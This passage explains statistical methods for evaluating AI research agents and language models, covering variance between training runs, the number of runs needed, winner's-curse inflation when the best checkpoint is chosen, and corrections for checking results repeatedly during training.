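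Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, for which most earlier papers had used three or five runs. They then drew small groups from the 100 runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. The published scores of several algorithms were well above or below the typical result, and the published order of two of them was probably wrong.

The usual summary, the median score across games, was part of the problem. To measure how many runs the median needed, Agarwal and colleagues compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs for the same precision. For error bars, they recommend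 a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the runs at random within each game and recalculates the summary. Its intervals were accurate with ten runs but too narrow with three.

Neither tool carries over directly to research agents. The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of scores, so if one training run in five collapses on every task, the mean hides the collapse. The bootstrap redraws runs separately for each task, which assumes that luck on one task doesn't affect another. That held for Agarwal and colleagues, who trained a separate agent for each game in each run, or 78 agents for three runs on 26 games. A research agent is trained once and then attempts every task, so three runs produce only three agents, and a lucky run can raise all of its scores together. The bootstrap would ignore this shared luck and make the interval much too narrow.

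Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, provide a bootstrap that fits this case. They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different initial weights and orders of training text. Their procedure resamples whole training runs and, separately, test examples, so all the scores from a lucky run stay together. But training an agent 25 times is often impractical, and Colas and colleagues advise against any bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. For a handful of runs, an interval based on Student's t-distribution is safer.

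### How much language models vary between runs

The widely cited *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine published models on mathematics problems, running each model 20 times with different random seeds. The standard deviation of a model's score was 5 to 15 points, and it was largest on contests with only 30 or 40 questions. The study then retested models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. One starting model averaged 28.7% over ten attempts at a 30-question contest. Open-RS1, a version of that model whose developers had reported large gains, averaged 28.9%. Only one descendant of the starting model, DeepScaleR, was clearly better across benchmarks, and it averaged 37.0% on the same contest.

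DeepScaleR's 8.3-point gain is more than three standard errors if repeats are the only source of noise. But Hochlehnert and colleagues tested one released checkpoint of each model. Their results show that repeat noise alone could explain many reported gains, and that the DeepScaleR checkpoint is better than its starting model. Finding out whether its recipe would succeed again would require training the model again.

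Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training data and recipes by their scores on 1,000 questions. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set some initial weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than every effect they had measured, and five conclusions they had already written down no longer held. In the low-scoring run, the model did much worse on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% in the other two runs.

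They put the sampling error of a benchmark this size at ±3.4 points and describe training variance as roughly twice as large. They seem to be comparing standard deviations, not variances. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which makes the training spread about 2.5 times the sampling spread in standard deviations and about six times in variances. The model learned by imitating worked examples, so runs can diverge widely even without the feedback loop of reinforcement learning.

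Other recent papers found much smaller spreads. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three runs each of two reinforcement-learning methods on models of two sizes. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of a standard method averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5, but their scores on a single 30-question contest ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. Averaging over many questions removes much of the noise. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a seed check when the runs agree.

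The closest evidence for research agents comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained two models of different sizes, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. On new tasks of familiar kinds, success rose from 24.8% to 52.4% for the smaller model and from 35.6% to 69.2% for the larger one. Training luck does not plausibly explain gains that large, even if results varied as much between training runs as the Greek model's did. On ten tasks with unfamiliar data sources or prediction targets, the gains were 16 and 17 percentage points. For those gains, the choice of tasks is a bigger worry than training luck, because both models were tested on the same ten tasks and more training runs would not change that.

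Some measurements are much more stable than others. In the Greek study, accuracy varied too much to be useful, but all three models reasoned in Greek and wrote explanations of similar length. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) describes a method that rewards unusual correct solutions to contest problems. In the main training run, the method raised the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt from 7.6% to 8.6%, but in the other two runs the standard method did better on this measure, by 0.1 and 0.5 points. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts rose in all three runs, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, so only this gain was repeated.

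### The number of training runs a claim needs

The number of runs needed comes from the same power calculation as before. Suppose a team compares two training methods (the arms of the comparison) and trains R agents with each. The scores of agents trained by the same method have a standard deviation of s.

1. The average of one arm has a variance of s²/R.
2. The difference between two independent averages has a variance of 2s²/R.
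3. For 80% power, the true gain has to be 2.8 standard errors, so gain² = 2.8² × 2s²/R.
4. Solving for R gives 2 × 2.8² = 15.7 times s² divided by gain².

The result is:

**training runs per arm ≈ 15.7 × variance between runs / gain²**

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per arm to detect a 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 points | 36 | 16 | 6 |
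| 5 points | 99 | 44 | 16 |

The formula treats the spread as known. Estimating it from the runs requires the t-distribution, which adds about one run per arm when the formula gives fewer than about ten. Detecting a 5-point gain with a spread of 3 points therefore takes 7 runs per arm. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) measured a spread of about 5 points in small-scale experiments, which led to the numbers in the bottom row. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted 90% power, which raises the constant from 15.7 to 21. They needed about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, and didn't have the resources for either.

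A transfer gain takes fewer training runs to establish than a difference between two methods. The starting agent is fixed, so only the trained agents vary between runs, and the constant halves to about 7.9. With a spread of 3 points, showing a 2-point gain over the starting agent takes about 18 training runs, compared with 72 for a 2-point difference between two methods, provided the team measures the starting agent precisely. The result supports only the claim that training helps. To show that a new ingredient in the training contributed to the gain, the team has to train a second set of agents without it.

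Pairing can also reduce the number of training runs needed. If both methods use the same seeds, the team can subtract the scores seed by seed, as it does with tasks. For the smaller model in *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method was ahead by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with about 0.76 if the runs had been independent with the same spread. But pairing helps only if the seeds that raise one method's score also tend to raise the other's. It did not help in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, where the differences in first-attempt success varied slightly more than they would have for independent runs.

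The number of training runs needed grows with the square of the spread between runs, so a more stable recipe can help more than a bigger budget. Verma found that training with weights compressed to 4 bits gave about a third of the spread of the usual 16-bit format, which cut the requirement from 56 runs to about 7. That reduction holds only if the spread really fell, and a small sample of runs gives a poor estimate of spread. If each estimate came from three runs, two equally variable set-ups would show at least a threefold difference in spread about one time in five. A laboratory that trains in 16 bits would also need evidence that results from the 4-bit format carry over.

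Evaluating each trained agent with more repeats would reduce the spread, and would take less compute than training more agents. The s in the formula is the spread of measured scores, so it includes noise from repeats. With 20 tasks, three repeats and the earlier σ of 0.30, this noise alone gives an agent's average score a standard error of 3.9 points. Three equally good agents from separate training runs would still appear to differ by about that much. With enough repeats, nearly all of the remaining spread would come from training.

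### What three runs can establish

Recent papers often use three training runs. With three measurements, a 95% interval is about ±2.5 standard deviations (the critical value, 4.30, divided by the square root of three). This applies to the average score of one method, its average gain over a fixed starting agent, or the average of three paired differences. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the interval is ±7.5 points, which is wider than most reported transfer gains. Three paired differences are enough in *The Illusion of Diversity* because they vary so little that the interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.6 points. For the Greek model, the interval runs from about 63% to 85%.

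Papers often add that the new method won with every seed. With three seeds, one of two equally good methods would win every comparison 25% of the time. That chance falls below 5% only with at least six seeds. Three wins out of three are convincing only when the wins are large compared with the spread across seeds, as they are in *The Illusion of Diversity*.

With only three runs, the estimate of the spread between runs is also rough. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which they calculate is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. In *PRIOR* (2026), on preparing models to use tools, three runs from one starting point had a standard deviation of 0.19 points and three from another had 1.08. A ratio this extreme would arise about 6% of the time even if both starting points gave equally variable results, so it doesn't establish that the first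 is more stable.

A team that underestimates the spread between runs will plan too few of them. In an example from Colas and colleagues, an experiment needs 17 runs per arm, but the team chooses seven because its five-run pilot study underestimated the spread by 40%. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which few groups that train large language models could afford. A laboratory can instead pool the spread from its past experiments, as long as the recipes are similar. It can also test one change across many recipes. The only effect on accuracy that survived in the Greek study was a 6.9-point difference between two types of recipe, estimated from 15 separately trained models.

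A second run is still much better than none. It gives a very imprecise estimate of the spread, but it can show that a recipe's results differ between runs by more than the gain its developers want to report. Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise making this check before comparing variants of a recipe.

### Is one good agent enough?

Whether the gain would appear again may not matter to someone who only wants to use a research agent. If A2 does better research than A0, it will go on doing so whether or not the team could produce another agent like it. Repeats and tasks are the right evidence for this claim, and the variance no longer includes η² because the claim covers only agents that have already been trained. Variation between runs can even help a developer, who can train several agents and release the best, as long as they test it again on fresh tasks.

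The objection fails if the claim is about the method. Sellam and colleagues distinguish conclusions about one trained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. BERT was a good test case because most research on it used the few copies that its developers had released. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of 25 newly trained copies. But it beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a reading test. Differences in the training set-up may explain part of this. Still, a researcher who had studied only the original could have credited BERT's design with a strength that most copies lack.

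The main claim in a paper on research agents is usually about a training method, such as that reinforcement learning on replication tasks improves research skill, or that a new reward works better than an old one. A single success shows only that the result is possible. Even when the original developer applies the same method to its next model, training will produce a different agent, which may not show the same gain.

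A single failure is equally weak evidence. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained their model only once, with the seed that scored 68.7, they could easily have abandoned a recipe that scored above 76 with both other seeds.

A better argument for a single run is that large agents take too much compute to train repeatedly. When one training run takes weeks on thousands of processors, 36 runs per arm are impractical, and requiring them would prevent anyone from publishing results about large agents. The developer can still report the gain of the agent it trained, with error bars for repeats and tasks, and measure the spread between runs on a smaller model. It is uncertain whether the spread at small scale predicts the spread at large scale, so the small runs support the claim about the method only to the extent that it does. That assumption can be badly wrong without changing the conclusion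 if the gain is 20 points and comparable recipes vary by one or two, but not if the gain is 3 points.

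## How much does choosing the best checkpoint inflate the result?

The invented team's chosen checkpoint, A2, gained 11 points on the selection benchmark but only 5 on the held-out tasks. One likely reason is the winner's curse, in which the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true quality of its checkpoint. At the noise levels calculated earlier for research benchmarks, this bias can reach about 5 points for the best of five checkpoints and 11 points for the best of a hundred. A team that reports the score it used to choose its checkpoint could therefore report a sizeable gain when there was none.

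### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose k checkpoints have the same true gain, and their measured gains are independent and normally distributed around it with a standard error of e.

1. Each measured gain is the true gain plus e times a random draw from a standard bell curve.
2. The team keeps the highest measured gain, which is the true gain plus e times the largest of the k draws.
3. The largest draw is below some value x only if all k draws are. If one draw is below x with probability Φ(x), all of them are with probability Φ(x)ᵏ. For five draws, this reaches one half at x = 1.13, so half the time the luckiest of five checkpoints scores at least 1.13 standard errors too high.
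4. Averaging over all possible outcomes gives a constant, c, which is 1.16 for five draws.

The result is:

**inflation = c × e**

The earlier worked example had 20 tasks. The standard error of a gain was 4.5 points with ten repeats and 6.4 points with three.

| Checkpoints compared | c | Inflation with ten repeats (points) | Inflation with three repeats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
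| 5 | 1.16 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.3 | 16.1 |

Inflation is proportional to the noise but grows only slowly with the number of checkpoints. Going from ten candidates to a hundred, roughly the number AIDE² tries, raises it by about 60%.

### Similar checkpoints and real differences in quality

The table is a worst case, because checkpoints from one training run usually share some of their error and differ somewhat in quality.

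Shared error comes from several places. The team subtracts the same starting agent's score from every checkpoint's score, so a mistake in that score moves all the gains together. The checkpoints also attempt the same tasks, which may happen to suit all of them. An error common to every checkpoint cannot affect which one wins, so only the rest of the error causes the winner's curse. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of r, the formula becomes:

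**inflation = c × e × √(1 − r)**

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the shared error for language models that rewrite their own instructions. Its figures imply a correlation of 0.40 to 0.56 between the errors of competing rewrites. With that much correlation between checkpoints, the inflation for the best of ten would fall from 6.9 points to about 5.

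Real differences in quality reduce the bias because a checkpoint can then win on merit. Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of s across checkpoints. The measured gains then have a variance of s² + e², of which the fraction s² / (s² + e²) is real. On average, the same fraction of the winner's lead over the other checkpoints is real, and the rest is luck. With ten checkpoints, independent errors and a standard error of 4.5 points:

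| Standard deviation of true gains (points) | Winner's measured lead over the average checkpoint | Real part | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| 4.5 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 15.5 | 12.4 | 3.1 |

Late in training, when checkpoints have nearly stopped improving, the first two rows are probably the most realistic.

### Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its score

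Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is legitimate and often helps. In the third row of the table, the chosen checkpoint really is 4.9 points better than the average checkpoint, but it would be a mistake to report the 9.8-point gain measured on the selection benchmark.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much choosing the best checkpoint helps in *PARETORSI-GYM*, a benchmark where an AI agent tries to improve a small language model by picking its training data. A run has five rounds and covers five domains: mathematics, code, finance, medicine and science. After each round, the software trains the small model on the chosen data and shows the agent the model's scores on "proxy" benchmarks. After the run, the researchers test the saved models on held-out questions that the agent never saw. They report scores for both the final model and the "proxy-best" model, the one with the highest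 average proxy score.

They tested three agents on three small models. For Claude Code and Codex, the averages cover three training seeds per model. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the proxy-best round was not the last one. Averaged over the small models and domains, Claude Code's proxy-best models gained 2.3 points on the held-out questions, while its final models gained 1.0 point, based on their published scores. For Codex, the gains were 0.6 and 0.3 points. Choosing by proxy score therefore seems to have more than doubled Claude Code's gain. The winner's curse does not inflate the 2.3 points, because the held-out questions played no part in the choice. The main results give no spread across seeds, so it is unclear how much of the 1.3-point advantage another set of runs would reproduce.

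Research agents also select their best result within a single attempt at a task. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on 22 past contests from Kaggle, a data-science competition website. In each attempt, an agent writes many candidate solutions in 24 hours, scores them on validation data and submits the best. The submission is then graded on test data that the agent can't see. Submitting the solution with the best test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

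Toledo and colleagues call this "systematic overfitting", but a validation score can be misleading because the agent tuned the solution to quirks of the validation data or because the score is noisy. The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what better selection could achieve, because a solution chosen by test score may have been lucky on the test.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tried to separate the two explanations. The researchers took the scoring away from the agent and split each contest's labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% only to choose the final solution. With this procedure, longer searches no longer made results worse, and the agent's average position against human contestants rose from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72. They conclude that noisy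 evaluation had caused the apparent overfitting. Earlier agents had scored their own solutions, sometimes with bugs that raised the scores, and had split the data at random each time, so a mediocre solution could win by drawing an easy split. The result fits the starting point of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which asks why agents that repeatedly query the same validation data overfit it so little in practice, when in principle they could overfit badly.

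Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, give an unusually complete account of choosing among many checkpoints. They trained a network to correct the movements of a simulated two-armed robot and saved 181 checkpoints during one training run. They tested every checkpoint on 20 scenarios of one task, hanging up a mug, then the best 30 or so on 50 scenarios of each of two tasks, and finally the best six on 100 scenarios of each of four tasks. This took 7,980 trials, whereas testing every checkpoint on all the final scenarios would have taken 72,400. The winning checkpoint succeeded in 89.5% of trials. The paper says that its confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the scenarios and do not correct for selection. The earlier rounds also used some of the final scenarios, so any luck on those scenarios that helped a checkpoint reach the final round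 also raised its final score.

Huang and colleagues later tested three of the finalists on 200 scenarios per task. The winner scored 83.0%, and a version it had beaten by 1.5 points during selection scored 84.1%. The winner's score was 6.5 points lower than during selection, but the robot's success rate without any corrections also fell, from 82.0% to 74.6%, so the drop shouldn't be attributed to the winner's curse. The winner's advantage over the uncorrected robot rose slightly, from 7.5 to 8.4 points. The selection score was therefore a good guide to how much the corrections helped, though a poor guide to which finalist was best. That is plausible if the finalists were about equally good and all much better than the uncorrected robot.

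### Systems that keep every change that scores better

A developer who picks one checkpoint at the end of training chooses only once, while an agent that improves by rewriting itself chooses at every step. Each change the agent accepts becomes the version that later changes have to beat. Hu and Tang studied this process in language models that rewrite their own instructions, which takes little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times.

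In each generation, the model sees its current instruction and four questions that it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The system scores them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. It uses the same questions in all 20 generations. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 questions that the system never used. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

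The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, at least on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace. When most changes are harmful, a change that appears to help is more likely to have been lucky. Suppose a change lowers the score by 4.5 points and the standard error is also 4.5 points. The change will appear to help about one time in six, with an average measured gain of 2.4 points in those cases. That gain is 6.9 points too high, which is as much as the overestimate from picking the best of ten equally good checkpoints, even though only one candidate was tested.

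Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests before the main study. The study had 288 runs, covering four combinations of model and task, nine combinations of acceptance rule and selection-set size, and eight seeds for each pairing of the two. When the system kept every change that scored better, its final score on the selection questions was higher than its accuracy on held-out questions, by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

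A larger selection set also produced better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's held-out gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256. A larger set did not clearly help on GSM8K.

#### How a lucky change becomes locked in

Suppose the current instruction has a true score of 60 points but scores 70 on the 16 selection questions because it happens to suit them. A rewrite with a true score of 65 will usually score about 65 on those questions, unless it happens to suit them too, and the system will reject it. Because the questions never change, the current instruction keeps its advantage in every later generation, so a mistaken acceptance can block real improvements for the rest of the run.

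Hu and Tang call this lock-in and found patterns consistent with it. With 16 questions, the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations and 13.6 points in the last ten. The measured gains from changes accepted later in a run were too high by 5.2 points each. That is about half the overstatement their model predicts for fresh questions, as one would expect if an inflated score had made it harder for a new instruction to be accepted. But they did not run an experiment that isolates the cause. Few rewrites late in a run were clearly better than the current instruction anyway, so it is unclear how many real improvements the system missed.

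Drawing new questions in every generation would prevent lock-in, but in the one setting where it was tested, the held-out gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 without them. The system also accepted twice as many changes with new questions. The comparison had only three seeds. A plausible explanation is that when most rewrites are harmful, each new set of questions gives another harmful one a chance to be accepted, while an inflated current score blocks many of them.

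#### Stricter acceptance rules

The main study compared four rules for accepting a change:

- The greedy rule accepts the best rewrite if it scores higher than the current instruction.
- The significance test accepts it only if its advantage is significant at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The Bayesian rule uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are, lowers the measured gains accordingly, and accepts the best rewrite if its gain is still positive.

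The table gives average held-out gains in points with 16 selection questions. The last column covers all 32 runs of each rule.

| Rule | TREC, smaller model | TREC, larger model | Banking77 | GSM8K | Changes accepted (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 69 (19) |
| Significance test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 (0) |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 31 (5) |
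| Bayesian | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 50 (15) |

No stricter rule reliably beat the greedy one. Over all 32 pairs of runs, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points behind the greedy rule (p = 0.06), and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind it (p = 0.19). The significance test accepted only three changes, none of them harmful, and missed most of the available improvement on TREC.

The stricter rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh questions. The average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average Bayesian decision raised it by 0.28. This advantage disappeared in complete runs, possibly because lock-in already makes the greedy rule accept fewer changes, so a stricter rule mainly blocks good ones.

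#### Starting from something good

Most developers of research agents start from an agent that already works, which makes further real gains harder to find. Hu and Tang tested a similar case with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, by starting from an instruction that was already competent and trying to improve it. With 16 selection questions, the reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

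The same bias appeared in GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions. When GEPA started from a good instruction and used 16 validation questions, its validation scores implied a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Larger validation sets did not increase the real gains. Smaller sets let GEPA try many more instructions for the same budget, which seems to have made up for the noisier choices. A small validation set can therefore greatly inflate the reported gain without making the chosen instruction any worse.

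These experiments used small models, short instructions and questions with definite answers, so the exact figures will not carry over to research agents. But the noise is similar. The standard error of a measured gain was roughly 4 to 11 points with 16 questions, and the earlier formula gives 4.5 to 10 points for 20 research tasks with one to ten repeats.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest way to avoid the bias is not to select the best checkpoint. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, reports the checkpoint after 25 rounds of training and uses the earlier ones mainly to monitor progress. This takes no extra work and is unbiased if the researchers set the number of rounds before they see any scores. However, it gives up any gain from selection, which was over half of the improvement for Claude Code in Wang and colleagues' study.

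#### Testing the winner again

A team that picks its best checkpoint can retest it and the starting agent on data not used to pick it. Hu and Tang compared this method with the alternatives by using each to estimate the total gain of 151 runs that had used 16 selection questions. The true gain averaged 6.2 points. Typical error here means root-mean-square error, which includes both bias and random scatter.

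| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Bias (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection questions | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 fresh questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 fresh questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Using 64 fresh questions removed the bias and took a tenth as many evaluations as the improvement process. But the typical error was still nearly as large as the average gain. Fresh data alone doesn't make an estimate precise, so the power calculations for tasks and repeats still apply.

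For research agents, fresh data must include new tasks, not just repeated runs of the selection tasks. If the selected checkpoint happens to suit those tasks, it will have the same advantage when they are run again.

A team with a fixed collection of tasks has to divide them between choosing a checkpoint and testing it. With 40 tasks, an even split makes each score about 1.4 times as noisy as it would be with all 40. The choice gets worse and the final estimate less precise, but the estimate is unbiased. Hambardzumyan and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they withheld a fifth of each contest's labelled data from training.

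#### Correcting the original score

A team without fresh data can correct the selection score. The crudest correction is to subtract c × e, the inflation expected for equally good checkpoints. If the checkpoints differ in quality, this subtracts too much. In the last row of the earlier table of ten checkpoints, it would subtract 6.9 points when the real inflation is 3.1.

Widening the confidence interval is safer. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted 5% error rate by the number of checkpoints, so that all their intervals, including the winner's, are likely to contain the true gains at once. With a standard error of 4.5 points, an ordinary interval extends 8.8 points either side of the measured gain. The corrected interval extends 12.6 points for the best of ten checkpoints and 15.7 for the best of a hundred. This works even if the checkpoints' errors are correlated,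 although the interval is then wider than necessary. The team has to count every checkpoint it considered, including those it discarded after a quick look.

Shrinkage moves the winner's score towards the average of all the candidates. Suppose ten checkpoints have an average measured gain of 4 points, and the best measured gain is 14. If half of the variance between their scores reflects real differences, the best estimate of the winner's true gain is 4 plus half of the 10-point lead, or 9 points. This requires no extra runs, only the scores of the losing checkpoints and a good estimate of the noise. In the table above, shrinkage removed almost all of the bias on average, but it was still wrong by up to 8.5 points for individual combinations of model and task, because it cannot correct an error that all the candidates share.

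Conditional inference accounts for the fact that the winning checkpoint was chosen for its high score. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed the method in *Inference on Winners*. They look for the true values that would make the winner's score typical among the cases in which it comes first. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the calculation uses only the part of the winner's bell curve above the runner-up's score, because a lower score would not have won.

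The corrected estimate depends heavily on how close the top two scores are. Suppose the best checkpoint has a measured gain of 12 points with a standard error of 4.5. If the runner-up gained 3 points, the best checkpoint would probably have come first without any luck, and the corrected estimate is 11.9. If the runner-up gained 11 points, the corrected estimate is about −1, with a 95% interval from below −60 to +19. The method is correct in both cases, but when the scores are close, the interval is too wide to be useful. Andrews and colleagues therefore developed a hybrid method that limits its width. The best checkpoints of research agents often have nearly equal scores, so a team that uses conditional inference will usually need fresh data.

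### When different checkpoints win on different benchmarks

Teams often find that different checkpoints score best on different kinds of task. If several checkpoints are equally good, chance alone will usually produce this pattern, so it isn't enough to show that the agent gained some skills and lost others during training.

In the robotics study, the six finalists appeared to show a trade-off between two skills, but it disappeared when Huang and colleagues tested three of them on more scenarios. On the first test, a different finalist led on each of the four tasks. Success at turning a switch rose with every later checkpoint, from 78% to 89%, while the two latest checkpoints were the worst at hanging up the mug. On the larger test, the three finalists' success rates, from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, were 71.5%, 74.5% and 71.0% on the switch, and 73.5%, 72.0% and 73.5% on the mug.

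Wang and colleagues compared the model with the best proxy score to the round with the highest held-out score in each domain. The two differed in 43 of 45 comparisons, and the chosen model scored 2.0 points lower on average. They attribute this to having to deliver one model for all five domains. But the highest held-out score in each domain is the best of five noisy scores. If all five rounds were equally good, the chosen round would be the best in a given domain only one time in five. When a comparison averages three seeds, the chosen round would have to be the best in all three to match, which would happen less than 1% of the time. Chance would therefore produce a mismatch in about 42 of the 45 comparisons. The 2.0-point difference could also be chance. If two equally good rounds disagree on a fifth of 200 questions, the best of five such rounds will score about 2.6 points too high on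 average.

To show that checkpoints have different strengths, a team must find that the same ones win again on fresh tasks from each benchmark. Otherwise it should treat them as tied and choose one by a rule fixed in advance, such as the highest average across the selection benchmarks. Averaging also reduces the winner's curse. With three equally good checkpoints, four benchmarks and an independent standard error of 4.5 points on each, the winning average is expected to be 1.9 points too high. Reporting the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raises the expected error to 3.8 points on every score, and describes a combination of abilities that no single checkpoint has.

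If the checkpoint with the best selection score does badly on a held-out benchmark and an earlier checkpoint does well, the team may switch to the earlier one. That makes the held-out benchmark a selection benchmark, so the team needs a new held-out benchmark to measure the transfer gain.

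## What changes when results are checked repeatedly during training?

A team that collects results in stages can stop as soon as the results look convincing. This practice, called optional stopping, raises the false-positive rate of an ordinary significance test from 5% to about 14% with five checks and 19% with ten. Three kinds of test keep the rate at 5%, and one of them lets the team check whenever it likes. But if the team tests a new checkpoint at every check, it is also testing a new claim, so it needs stronger evidence for each one.

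### How repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose the invented team compares A2 with A0 on ten new tasks and finds no significant difference. It adds ten more tasks, repeats the significance test on all 20, and keeps adding tasks and retesting until the p-value falls below 5% or the budget runs out. Even if the two agents are equally good, the p-value drifts up and down as results arrive. The team stops the first time it sees a p-value below 5%, even if a few more tasks would have pushed it back up.

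Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how fast the error grows in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for two equally good treatments and equally spaced looks, with a 5% threshold at every look:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
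| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten separate experiments would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Checking one growing experiment ten times does so less often because each check includes all the earlier data. But the rate keeps rising with more checks, and a team that keeps checking until it finds a significant difference will always find one eventually. The gain it measures will also tend to be too high, because the evaluation often ends on a lucky streak.

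Cancer researchers in the 1970s often checked their results partway through, much as benchmark users do now. Pocock surveyed 40 trials and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

### Planning the looks in advance

If the team decides beforehand how many times it will check the results, it can use a stricter threshold at each check to keep the overall error rate at 5%. At each check, it divides the measured gain by its standard error to get a z-score, and stops if the z-score is above the threshold for that check.

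Pocock's boundary is the same at every look, while the O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high and falls. At look k of five, the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is 2.04 × √(5/k), which requires the same total lead each time. With 100 tasks, not counting ties, the new checkpoint must be more than 20 wins ahead at any look. The team cannot stop at the first look, after 20 tasks, because even winning all 20 would not be enough.

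| Look | Pocock: z-score (p-value) | O'Brien-Fleming: z-score (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 (1.58%) | 4.56 (0.0005%) |
| 2 | 2.41 (1.58%) | 3.23 (0.13%) |
| 3 | 2.41 (1.58%) | 2.63 (0.84%) |
| 4 | 2.41 (1.58%) | 2.28 (2.3%) |
| 5 | 2.41 (1.58%) | 2.04 (4.1%) |

To keep 80% power with five looks, a team has to allow for about 23% more data than a single test needs if it uses Pocock's boundary, but only about 3% more if it uses O'Brien-Fleming. According to course slides from SISCER, a summer school in medical statistics, Pocock recommends against his own boundary because the last threshold is so strict. O'Brien-Fleming also requires little extra data in online experiments. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look raised the maximum sample from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on which results could end the experiment.

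The team has to choose the boundary before it sees any data, because the choice can decide the result. Pocock applies his boundary to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of 3.9%. That is above Pocock's threshold of 1.58%, and he calls the difference "interesting but inconclusive". The same p-value is just below the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 4.1%, so the difference would have counted as significant under that boundary.

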